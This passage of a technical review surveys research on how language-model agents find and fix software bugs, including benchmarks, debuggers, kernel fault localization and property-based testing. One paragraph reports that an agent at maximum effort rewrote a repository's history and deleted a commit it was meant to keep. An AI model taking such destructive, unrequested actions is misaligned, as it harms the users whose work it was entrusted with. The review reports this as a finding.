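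Instructing the model to reason made a much larger difference in Jiang and colleagues' study than in Xiao and colleagues'. Jiang and colleagues' model had to find the relevant code in a very long prompt and then write a patch. Xiao and colleagues supplied the faulty file and asked only for line numbers, so their task required less reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also examined what models write while they reason about a bug. They divided 52 bug-fixing traces from four models into short segments and labelled each by hand. Diagnosis and localization made up 46.1% of the segments, and planning the repair made up another 37.1%. The models checked a proposed answer in only 4.8% of segments, compared with 34.3% when they wrote new code.

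The models often switched between diagnosis and planning, and some of these switches probably corrected earlier mistakes. But they rarely tested a finished repair against an example, a check that would catch a wrong step. The percentages are approximate because the sample left out traces of more than 3,000 tokens and the two main annotators initially agreed on only 69% of the labels.

Longer reasoning did not reliably produce more repairs. Huang and colleagues cut stored reasoning traces short and had Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, write a repair from what was left.

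| Part of Qwen3-32B's own trace supplied | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 6.8% |
| First half | 7.7% |
| First three quarters | 8.7% |
| All of it | 7.7% |

In the separate set of runs, the same model fixed 3.5% without any trace. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first quarter of the reasoning, perhaps because the model settles on a diagnosis early. But the highest and lowest results in the table differ by only about six bugs, and Huang and colleagues treat this as weak evidence. The model also already had the faulty function. When the fault is several modules away, the model may not find the decisive fact until much later in its reasoning.

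### Predicting values across files

All of these experiments measure the outcome of a diagnosis, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, tested one part of the reasoning by itself: working out what value a program produces. Their benchmark, RepoReason, takes a check from a project's tests and hides the expected value. For the shop, the task might be:

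```python
assert cart_total(items, config) == ____
```

An agent can search and read the repository but can't run or change anything. It has to predict what the code does, even if the code is wrong, so for goods priced at 100 and a rate of 20, the correct answer would be 2100. To stop models from remembering the answers, the researchers changed the inputs of existing tests and ran the code to get new values. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 73.2% of the original versions correctly and 61.0% of the changed ones.

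The benchmark has 2,492 tasks from seven Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 67% correct overall, 80% on easy tasks and 47% on hard ones. GPT-5.2 scored 76% on easy tasks and 31% on hard ones, but it had also assigned the difficulty levels, so its results are not independent evidence that the levels are accurate. Sonnet scored about 80% on NetworkX, a library for graphs, but only 51% on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra that supplied 1,000 of the tasks. The models' scores differed widely on projects that generate code as they run. On attrs, which writes parts of a class automatically, Sonnet scored 72% and two other models scored 43%.

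Li and colleagues measured three things that might make a task hard:

- the amount of code that affects the answer
- the number of steps in which the program changes a value
- the number of separate inputs that the answer depends on

Accuracy fell noticeably beyond about 600 lines of relevant code or 100 steps. With more than 20 inputs, every model except Claude scored below 40%.

In two of the failures, the agent combined most of the facts but left one out. One task, from the page template library Jinja, involved grouping items by a field that some of them lacked. The agent accounted for the default value but not for the function sorting the items first, so it predicted two groups instead of one. In NetworkX, an agent listed the paths between two points correctly but did not apply a limit of two links, so it included paths with three and four.

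Li and colleagues conclude that combining many inputs is the main bottleneck. The number of inputs had the strongest link with errors, but even that link was weak. Its strongest correlation with correct answers was −0.234, for GPT-5.2, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether that model was right. Most of what makes a task hard for these models must be something else, such as the kind of logic in SymPy.

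The average RepoReason task had 94 steps. If errors were independent, a model would need to get each step right 99.6% of the time to reach Sonnet's 67%. Models probably don't execute every step, since many repeat a loop that a careful reader can summarize. Either way, the earlier illustration's 90% accuracy per step is too pessimistic for simple operations on values. It may be closer for decisions such as which function to read next or which of two modules is wrong, but RepoReason doesn't test those.

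### Separating reasoning from tools and model strength

The clearest evidence for reasoning comes from experiments that kept the model and its information the same, and the gains were modest. With all the code in its prompt, Opus 4.5 found every hunk for three more bugs out of 36 when it used the template, and switching on reasoning let Qwen3-32B fix about 15 more out of 328. Other changes had larger effects. Without the template, Opus 4.5 located 11 more bugs out of 90 than Sonnet 4.5 did. Removing SHERLOC's tools lowered its best model's score by 13 percentage points, even though the model could still reason at any length.

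In an agent, these contributions overlap because the reasoning determines what the agent reads. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classifies what agents do at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. At higher settings, the agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on inferring from what they already knew, and more on retrieving information and interpreting and checking results. A better score at high effort may therefore come as much from better evidence as from better logic.

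Agents often reason about what code does without being told to. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) found such reasoning in 67% of tasks on average across 14 combinations of model and harness, and agents resolved a larger share of those tasks than of the others. They reasoned this way more often on harder issues, so easier bugs don't explain the difference. The result still doesn't show that the reasoning helped, because an agent may be more likely to reason about the code once it has found the right part of the repository.

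More effort doesn't always help, even when it leads to more checking. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same software tasks and found that the model did more checking at higher effort, both when it succeeded and when it failed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a repository, and its lower-effort run passed. At maximum effort, it checked its work more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to keep.

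Extra reasoning is least useful when the reported bug does not exist. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents received such reports, and the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error. Telling the model in the prompt that "no change" was an acceptable answer had a larger effect.

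## Running the program to test a diagnosis

An explanation of a failure based on reading the code implies that certain variables will hold certain values. Running the program shows their actual values, and if these differ from the predicted ones, the explanation is wrong.

Agents sometimes diagnose a bug without running the program, even when they could. Evdokimova (2026), in *Did Your AI Agent Run the Debugger?*, describes a file-autocomplete feature that failed on Windows when it tried to list the contents of `C:\Config.Msi`, a protected folder. An agent using Opus 5 had a checklist with four steps: gather facts, form a hypothesis, run an experiment, change the code. It read the log, found the unguarded call and concluded that a protected folder had passed an earlier check. It then skipped the experiment and wrote a patch that returned an empty list. The explanation was plausible, and a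 single run on an unreadable folder would have tested it. Evdokimova works on a plug-in that gives agents a debugger, and this single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Testing the diagnosis of the shop's invoice

The first step is to reproduce the failure. SWE-bench withholds the developers' tests, so an agent usually has to write its own script from the bug report. For the online shop, the script could be:

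```python
# reproduce.py
from types import SimpleNamespace
from config.loader import load_config
from invoice.render import total_line

config = load_config({"tax_rate": "20"})
items = [SimpleNamespace(price=60), SimpleNamespace(price=40)]
print(total_line(items, config))   # Total: 2100.00
```

The agent then reduces the input. Replacing the two items with one that costs 100 gives the same wrong total, so the number of items doesn't matter. Setting the tax rate to 0 gives the correct total of 100.00, so the failure depends on the tax. The script also runs without the shop's website and database, which makes each run faster and rules out faults there.

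Next, the agent adds a line at the start of `add_tax` that prints `net` and `config.tax_rate`. A breakpoint, which pauses the program at a chosen line, would show the same values. Before running the script again, the agent works out what the new line should print under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Predicted `net` | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| The cart adds up the prices wrongly | 1750 | 0.20 |
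| The cart adds a delivery charge of 2000, and there is no tax | 2100 | 0 |
| The rate arrives as a percentage | 100 | 20 |

The program prints 100 and 20, which refutes the first two hypotheses. The output matches the third, but this is weaker evidence, because any other explanation that predicts 100 and 20 would also fit.

Finally, the agent changes the code and reruns the script. Repairing either the loader or the pricing module gives 120.00, so the rerun confirms that the rate caused the failure but doesn't show which module to repair. Tests of other modules that use the rate might help the agent choose.

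According to *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026), a trace, which records a program's steps and values, also spares the model long simulations in which errors compound. The model can look up the values and check whether they make sense. It still needs information about what the program should do, because a trace of the shop program doesn't show that 20 is wrong.

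### Scoring lines by test coverage

The older coverage-based method ignores the values and looks for lines that failing tests execute more often than passing ones. The Ochiai formula gives each line a suspiciousness score:

s = ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep))

- ef is the number of failing tests that execute the line.
- nf is the number of failing tests that do not execute it.
- ep is the number of passing tests that execute it.

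Suppose the shop has two failing tests, both for taxed invoices, and three passing tests. One passing test prints an untaxed invoice. The other two check the login and search pages, but they also load the configuration because they start the program.

| Line | ef | nf | ep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` in `add_tax` | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82 |
| `return` in `load_config` | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 / √(2 × 5) = 0.63 |

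The loader scores lower because every test runs it. The lines in the cart and invoice modules are correct, but they also score 0.82 because they run in the same three tests as `add_tax`. A programmer working down the list would read both of those modules and the one containing `add_tax` before the loader.

Coverage also tends to be too broad. According to *IssueExec* (2026), a single test may execute hundreds of functions, so its system also records which function called which, and a model uses these records to separate relevant code from general utilities. Coverage can still be a useful filter for a model. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) cites SieveFL, which combines the coverage of failing tests with similarity of meaning. SieveFL discarded 79% of candidate functions and cut input tokens by 49% without lowering accuracy@1.

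### Giving agents a debugger

Microsoft researchers built *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025), an environment for testing whether models can use an interactive debugger. The basic agent can view files, edit them and run the tests. A second agent also has pdb, Python's standard debugger, and a third gets pdb only after five attempted edits. Each agent can take up to 50 steps and make up to ten edits. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

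| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

The debugger appears to have helped the stronger models a lot. But without it, every model except Claude spent most of its steps editing, and some may have used up their ten edits before diagnosing the bug. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from investigating before editing. The agents could also read the tests, which SWE-bench normally hides, so these scores aren't comparable with most other SWE-bench scores.

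One of the small programs in debug-gym is a shopping cart whose total of 10.225 should round to 10.23. Claude used the debugger to evaluate `round(10.225, 2)` and compare it with 10.23. Python gives 10.22, so Claude switched to a library that rounds as the test expects. GPT-4o and Llama fixed the cart's discount calculation but failed the rounding test.

Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, found that pdb barely helped the same Claude model. It raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite from 43.3% to 44.3%, compared with an 11-point increase in debug-gym. This is probably because their basic agent could already run shell commands and its own scripts, while debug-gym's could run only the tests. Much of debug-gym's gain may therefore have come from being able to run small experiments, which doesn't require a debugger.

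pdb is also expensive for an agent, because each command needs another call to the model and typically reveals only one line or value. In the 191 SWE-bench Verified tasks where Claude tried pdb, it used the command for moving to the next line about ten times on average. It gave up on debugging in 53% of those tasks.

Xiang and colleagues therefore built a debugger that reports on a whole function call at once. The report gives the function's arguments, each statement it executed, the variables that changed and the value it returned. For the shop, a report on `add_tax` would show 100 and 20 going in and 2100 coming out. The agent can also move backwards and forwards in time through the run. If it set a breakpoint on `load_config`, it could go back to when the rate of 20 entered the program, even though no call leads there from the pricing module.

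| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | Resolve rate | Patches covering the right functions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 55.0% | 61.6% | $1.02 |
| pdb | 55.8% | 60.2% | $1.62 |
| Reports on function calls | 63.8% | 66.4% | $1.28 |

In one Django bug, a program had turned off the automatic escaping of special characters in web pages, but Django escaped them anyway. The agent printed the setting from two objects at the same point in the run. It was off in the template engine, as intended, but on in the object that the engine passed on to render the page. As in the shop example, each piece of code looked reasonable by itself, but comparing the two values revealed the mismatch.

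The new debugger helped weaker models less. GPT-4o's resolve rate rose from 32.6% to 36.2%, and Qwen3's from 29.2% to 31.4%. Qwen3 used the debugger on only 28% of the tasks, compared with 71% for Claude.

How an agent connects to the debugger can matter even more. The agent in *InspectCoder* (2025) sets breakpoints and experiments with a paused program through a layer of software that tracks the debugger's state. Daxerer and colleagues report that without this layer, the agent's repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7%.

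### Newer models on short programs

By October 2026, models could locate nearly all faults in short programs without running them. Daxerer and colleagues inserted 610 single-line faults into solutions to programming exercises, most of them under 25 lines long. They also rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that preserved its behaviour, such as renaming variables or restructuring loops. They gave the models the exercise description and told them that there was exactly one bug. The table shows how often the models identified the faulty statement in the rewritten programs.

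| Model | No tools | Tools optional | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Encouraging the models to use tools multiplied their token use by 15 to 27. When the tools were optional, the models opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. Sol and Qwen nearly always ran short test scripts instead, while Luna usually ran nothing. Luna and Qwen still got most of the improvement with optional tools, which is consistent with small experiments mattering more than a debugger.

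The rewriting had given some conditions two negations that cancelled out, as in "not not ready". In about 70% of their new errors on the most heavily restructured programs, Luna and Qwen identified one of these conditions as the bug. The conditions look suspicious, but running the program shows that they work correctly.

These results don't carry over to a large repository. The exercises come with precise specifications and fit easily into the context window, and the models had probably seen some of them in training. In the shop, the model has to find the relevant files and infer an unwritten rule before it can decide what to test.

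### Crashes in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains more than 40 million lines of code. A kernel crash usually stops the whole machine and erases the record of which lines ran, so the Ochiai formula can't be applied. Developers still have a crash report with a stack trace, and often a small test program that triggers the crash.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Linux Kernel Fault Localization*, get further evidence by altering the test program. Their system, CoHiKer, works in four steps:

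1. A language model changes one argument at a time in the test program's requests to the kernel, trying to prevent the crash.
2. The system runs each version until it has three that do not crash.
3. The model compares these with the versions that do crash and infers what triggers the bug.
4. It uses that explanation to rank files, then functions.

In one example, the stack trace pointed to the kernel's memory management and process code, but the fault was in `fs/proc/task_mmu.c`. The test program opened a file that describes a process's memory and requested a scan of that memory. Examining a different process or setting the size argument to zero prevented the crash, but doubling the length of a memory range did not. From this, the model inferred that the scan itself mishandled a valid request, and it ranked the correct function first.

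Wang and colleagues tested the system on 210 bugs, using DeepSeek-V3.

| Bugs | File, first guess | File, first ten | Function, first guess | Function, first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.2% | 89.0% | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Location named in the report | 69.8% | 98.8% | 57.7% | 93.7% |
| Location not named in the report | 6.1% | 55.1% | 5.1% | 34.3% |

Most of the successes were on bugs whose reports already named the faulty file or function. The first guess was right for only three of the 49 bugs whose reports did not name the file. Agentless got none of these right, and LinuxFL+, another system for kernel bugs, got two.

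Without the altered test programs, first-guess accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.3% for files and from 32.9% to 26.8% for functions. The run-time evidence therefore helped the model find the right function but made little difference to finding the right file.

Other agents run the kernel to check a repair. *kAgent* forms hypotheses from execution logs and tests each patch by trying to reproduce the crash. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* uses stack traces and the commits that introduced the bugs. Its patches from GPT-5 Thinking passed for up to 43.4% of 143 kernel bugs, at a cost of less than $0.20 per bug.

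### When the failure won't come back

All of these methods require reproducing the failure, which is often difficult. Wang and colleagues could reproduce only 88 of 279 kernel bugs from an existing collection, which they attribute to differences between their machines and the original cloud servers. They then collected 684 more and reproduced 122 of them. The system's scores therefore apply to a minority of bugs that were relatively easy to trigger. An agent running on Linux would also have trouble reproducing Evdokimova's bug, since it would have no `C:\Config.Msi` to open. Reproducing a fault in a device driver may require the device itself.

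Races are especially hard to diagnose by running the program. A race is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two threads, or parallel strands of a program, act. Suppose the shop has one lamp left and two customers buy it at the same moment. The threads handling their orders both read a stock of 1 and approve the sale, so the shop sells a lamp it doesn't have. If a debugger pauses one thread, the other finishes first and the fault doesn't appear. Even adding a line that prints the stock can change the timing enough to hide the fault.

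A successful rerun also proves little. If a race causes a failure in 1% of runs, the unrepaired program has a 90% chance of passing ten runs in a row (0.99¹⁰). That chance falls below 5% only after about 300 runs. Xiang and colleagues' debugger faces the same problem because it reruns the program about five times per task and relies on the program behaving the same way each time. They list concurrency (several activities running at once) as one of its weaknesses.

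Run-time evidence is valuable for concurrency bugs when it is available. In the kernel experiment, the ranking score was higher the nearer the correct location was to the top of the list. Removing the altered test programs lowered this score by 27% for concurrency bugs, compared with 18% for memory bugs.

### Eight incidents in a live system

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) followed Claude Code as it debugged a company's system for sending marketing messages. The agent could read all the code and run the program with a local database. It could also search some of the live system's logs, but a person had to run its queries on the live database. A lock, which gives one activity temporary sole use of some data, could cause a problem and be gone before the results came back.

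Five of the eight incidents depended on concurrency, and the agent's first diagnosis was wrong in all five. Its first fix worked in two of the other three. In the third, the program crashed because it loaded a whole audience of customers into memory, and a small local database would not reproduce that crash. The agent's first fix was to add memory, which stopped the crashes but left the cause in place.

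In one of the concurrency incidents, the program got stuck because its next step needed a database row that it had already locked. The agent first tried saving the row earlier, but the logs soon showed 12 more failures in six minutes. The third change worked. In another incident, measurements ruled out six hypotheses, and the eventual fix was to raise a limit in the live settings from five to eight, without changing the code.

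Pinto concludes that a lack of access to the live system limited the agent more than its reasoning did. The agent lacked some needed access in all five concurrency incidents, but it also made a reasoning error in four of them, so the evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two causes. Pinto also directed the agent, and an open model from DeepSeek handled about 79% of the calls. A stronger model might have avoided some of the wrong diagnoses.

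### Failures spread over several machines

If the shop's pricing module ran as a separate service, a breakpoint in the cart would show 100 going out and 2100 coming back, but not the rate. Pausing the pricing service to find the rate might make the cart stop waiting and report a different failure. *DDBench* (2026) reports that studies of such systems have repeatedly found that the hardest bugs come from violations of communication rules, timing across machines, and partial failures, where one part stops and the rest keep running.

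Debugging these systems often means working from whatever evidence the original failure left. *Inquest* (2026) describes an agent that does this using logs, without ever running the program. The evidence can be limited. Of the 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems in *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 75 had reports with no usable stack trace from the system's own code. The other 45 reports showed where the program crashed, but the fault was in the same place in only 13 cases and in a different component in 26.

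The models received the bug report, any attached logs and the code. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding on average 86.1% of the faulty files but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks and 58.2% of the faulty lines. Agents often committed early to a plausible explanation near the symptom and rarely recovered if they had started in the wrong area. For one of the leading systems, the share of faulty blocks found also varied noticeably between repeated attempts at the same bug. This happened on 19% of the bugs, and on 29% of those with vague reports and no stack trace.

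## Looking for bugs that nobody has reported

Even a vague bug report shows that a program has gone wrong and gives some idea of how. Without one, the code may contain no bugs or dozens, and the model has to work out what the program should do, find code that does something else, and judge whether the difference matters.

Some unreported bugs can be detected with an oracle, which is a way to tell that a program has behaved incorrectly. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that crash it. Crashes work as an oracle whatever the program is for, because a crash is almost always wrong. Logic bugs give no such signal. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with a program's invariants, the implicit rules for how it should work. The online shop has a logic bug because it runs normally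 but prints 2100.00.

### Inferring a rule from the code

Suppose the shop hasn't opened yet, so no customer has seen a wrong invoice. A model reading the code could still notice that `add_tax` multiplies by `1 + config.tax_rate`, which is correct only if the rate is a fraction, while the settings file contains 20. But it would have to think of checking the tax rate's units. The shop should obey many other rules too, such as that prices are never negative and that the total doesn't depend on which item a customer adds first. Without a wrong total to explain, the model has no particular reason to start with the tax.

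The model can also state a looser rule and let the computer look for exceptions. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input of some kind, and a library generates inputs that might break it. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this, a test of the shop might be:

```python
from types import SimpleNamespace
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
from cart.checkout import cart_total
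from config.loader import load_config

@given(st.integers(1, 1000), st.integers(0, 100))
def test_tax_is_at_most_the_price(price, rate):
    config = load_config({"tax_rate": str(rate)})
    items = [SimpleNamespace(price=price)]
    assert cart_total(items, config) <= 2 * price
```

Hypothesis would soon find a counterexample, such as a price of 1 and a rate of 2, which give a total of 3. Whoever wrote the test didn't need to know the correct total or where the program calculates it.

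The test assumes the settings file holds a percentage between 0 and 100. If the shop's developers meant people to enter 0.20, the loader is correct and somebody typed the wrong number into the settings. The failed test shows a conflict between the code and the model's rule, and a person may still have to decide which is wrong.

### An agent that proposes and tests rules

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that writes property-based tests for existing code. The agent reads a function, module or package along with its documentation, and proposes rules the code should follow based on names, comments, type annotations and how other code uses it. It then writes and runs the tests.

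After each run, the agent checks whether a failing test is itself wrong or a passing test is too trivial to reveal a bug. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this, removed the wrapper and found a bug. It writes a bug report only when it is confident that the bug is real.

The researchers chose five of the agent's findings to send to the packages' maintainers, the people who look after the code.

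| Package | Rule the agent inferred | What the code did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Samples from a Wald distribution are positive | Sometimes returned negative numbers | Repair accepted |
| AWS Lambda Powertools | Slicing a dictionary and rejoining the pieces gives the original | Returned the first piece repeatedly | Repair accepted |
| CloudFormation plug-in | Different inputs have different hashes (short codes computed from data) | Gave every list the same hash | Repair submitted |
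| Tokenizers | A label's colour is a valid colour code | Left out a closing parenthesis | Repair accepted |
| dateutil | Easter falls on a Sunday | Returned other days for some years in the Julian calendar | Rejected as intended behaviour |

The NumPy rule is a fact about statistics, while the one about slicing a dictionary follows from the function's purpose. The dateutil maintainers replied that the dates were right for the calendar system involved, although the dateutil rule sounds as safe as the other two. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property to test.

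An unreported bug can still require ordinary fault localization after an agent has found a way to trigger it. In the NumPy case, the agent discovered the negative numbers, but its proposed repair was wrong. Maaz and colleagues traced the negative numbers to a calculation that lost precision by subtracting nearly equal numbers, and rewrote the formula.

Running Claude Opus 4.1 on more than 100 popular packages produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs, but only 32% to be valid and worth reporting. They had selected the 50 by hand, so the percentages may not apply to the rest.

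They then wrote a 15-point scoring guide and had the model use it to rank all the reports. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were also worth sending. Ranking therefore removed many weak reports, but it could also have pushed real bugs far down the list.

### Four methods on 21 old bugs

In December 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested how much the missing rule matters. Its researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression program zstd and one from Brotli, another compression program (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*).

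The model received the source code from before the repair. In the blind setting it had to infer the rule that the code broke, while in the informed setting the researchers supplied the rule. They compared four methods, all using Claude Mythos 5:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about possible bugs and tests them.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code always obeys a rule. A place where the argument fails may be a bug.
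- In assisted fuzzing, the model adds checks for the rules, and a fuzzer generates inputs that might break them.
- In symbolic execution, a tool treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would make the program take a particular path. The model directs the tool.

| Method | Found blind | Found informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
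| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Code review and proofs, the two methods that rely mainly on reading and reasoning, did best in both settings. They differed by only three bugs in the blind setting and one in the informed setting, which is too little to rank them. The 13 bugs counted for symbolic execution were also largely a result of reading, because the model found them while reviewing the source and the tool confirmed only two.

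An informal proof resembles the certificate that Ugare and Chandra used for reported bugs, and it has the same weakness, since no program can check it.

### How the experiment counted a bug

To score a run, the researchers ran the model's inputs through the versions of the program from before and after the developers' fix. If any input produced a different output or return value in the two versions, they counted the bug as found. They ran each method three times per bug and required only one success. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run but received no feedback on its score until the run ended.

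This means that no person or other model has to judge explanations, but it requires a repaired version of the program, which nobody has when looking for new bugs. For the shop, an order of 100 with a tax rate of 20 would count as a success because the total is 2100.00 before the repair and 120.00 after it, while an order with a rate of zero would not because the total is 100.00 both times.

The score doesn't measure whether the model named the faulty line. The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the broken rule, but with up to 3,000 inputs per bug, some could have succeeded by luck. Luck probably explains few of the successes, since fuzzing, which relies on trying many inputs, triggered only one bug even when it was given the rules.

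A blind run also scores nothing if it finds a real bug other than the one in the answer key. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the runs found 316 other bugs across all the models and methods. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. The blind scores therefore understate how many bugs the model could find, but they are still a fair test of whether it could find a particular one.

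### What the missing rule costs

When given the violated rule, the model found nine more bugs with code review and 13 more with informal proofs. It could evidently read the code well enough to find nearly all 21 bugs, so it missed most of the others without the rule because it wasn't looking for the right violation. A model searching SQLite without a hint has thousands of possible rules to consider and can't check every function against all of them.

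The rule probably also helped by narrowing the search. Telling a model that a tax rate must be a fraction gives it a rule to check and directs it to the few places in the shop's code that handle tax. Because the researchers knew what each bug was, they supplied only rules that the code broke. The gap therefore reflects both the difficulty of inferring an invariant and the difficulty of choosing where to look.

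Giving the model the faulty file but not the rule would help separate the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of knowing where to look. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in RepoDebug, and the models rarely identified the right line. However, those models were much older than Mythos 5 and may have miscounted lines, so the result is weak evidence about how Mythos 5 would do. Giving the model 50 plausible rules, only one of which the code breaks, would test the opposite case, in which the model has the rule but still has to search for the violation.

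This result is a practical reason to write rules down. A comment in the shop's `Config` class noting that `tax_rate` is a fraction would take a few seconds to write, and it would give a model searching for unreported bugs one stated rule to check the code against.

### Newer models, and what they remember

Anthropic also ran blind code review with nine models. Scores are available for five of them and rise steeply from the 2025 models to the latest.

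| Model | Bugs found blind, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 |

All 21 bugs were public, so the models' training data might have included descriptions of them. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. The newer models had memorized some of them, according to Antipov, so memorization may account for part of their lead. It can't easily explain the gap between Mythos 5's blind and informed scores, because it would be the same in both settings.

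Using recent bugs also limits the problem. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things", describes a benchmark of nine bugs that became public after the tested models' training data are believed to end. Several models can identify each bug when someone points them at it and tells them what to look for. If one of those models misses a bug in a blind run, the cause is probably its search rather than an inability to understand the code.

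Previously unknown bugs are better evidence still, since no model can have read about them. Anthropic used informal proofs to find more than 100 violations in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs for safety before the kernel runs them. In one, dating from 2020, the verifier relied on a rule that a certain pointer (a value that holds a memory address) is never zero, but applied it to a comparison of only 32 bits. The 32 bits compared can all be zero even when the full 64-bit address isn't, so the verifier drew an invalid conclusion and accepted an unsafe read.

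The same method found several dozen problems in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepts as safe, although it reads memory it has already released. Other developers traced the fault to a change made in April 2019.

Both targets have an unusually clear rule. The verifier should reject every unsafe program, and Rust code without the keyword `unsafe` should never touch invalid memory. So these searches were closer to the informed setting, where proofs found all 21 bugs. Code review found flaws in macOS and in Caliptra, an open-source hardware security project. In Caliptra, someone could have replaced a device's built-in software after it passed the check but before it was loaded, breaking the rule that only approved code runs.

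SQLite and the Linux kernel are also well-known projects. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on widely used software like that in their training data, and are likely to do worst on specialized systems such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. It gives no measurements, and results from these two projects can't test the claim because neither is a specialized system of this kind.

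### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof uses a precise language so that a program can check every step. The program catches any step a model skips, but somebody still has to choose which rule to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs for security rules in 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. The work also exposed bugs that nobody had noticed for years.

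Models can write the rule as well. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (b-erdem, 2026) describes a tool that infers an invariant from code and expresses it in TLA+, a language for specifying systems whose parts run at the same time. On etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, the tool produced a counterexample that matched an open bug report from April 2026. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, hadn't memorized the report because its training data ended before then. The same model found only one of Anthropic's 21 bugs, so a precise rule and an automatic search may help a weaker model a good deal, though one success on one system doesn't show how often the approach works.

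A proof can be valid and still miss the bug. If a model inferred from the shop's code that the total is always `net * (1 + tax_rate)`, it could prove this for every input, including a rate of 20. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its specification and its model of the program. In one case they discuss, Claude Opus 5.5 formalized part of Anthropic's software and produced 16 sets of repairs. The bugs were real, but such a run doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

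The model of a program can also differ from the program itself. Category Labs, which is verifying the Monad blockchain, found that a proof about a design can miss a bug that programmers introduce when they implement it. In another part of Monad, a proof about the C++ code exposed a defect that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

### Using a project's history

A past fix can reveal an unwritten rule that code elsewhere still breaks. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found a previously unknown flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. An earlier fix had added a missing bounds check on a stack, an area of memory with limited space, in one file, but another file still had the same fault. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the flaw could crash the program.

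The old fix gave Claude a specific pattern to look for, which is much of what a model lacks in a blind search. The added check showed which rule the developers cared about and what code looked like when it broke that rule.

Repair histories can't help find a mistake that nobody has made before, so some bugs have to be found from other clues. *Anthropic Says Claude Has Found Over 500 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in Production Software* describes bugs that Claude found in three projects, including Ghostscript, using three different lines of reasoning.

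Starting from new commits also narrows the search, because the model can look for what the changed lines might break instead of for any fault in the whole repository. At the database company Materialize, a script gives Claude one piece of work at a time in a fresh session, including every proposed change that is ready for review. Felsing (2026) explains in *Finding Bugs using LLMs* that the company ideally wants to find bugs before a change is merged into the main code.

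### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli

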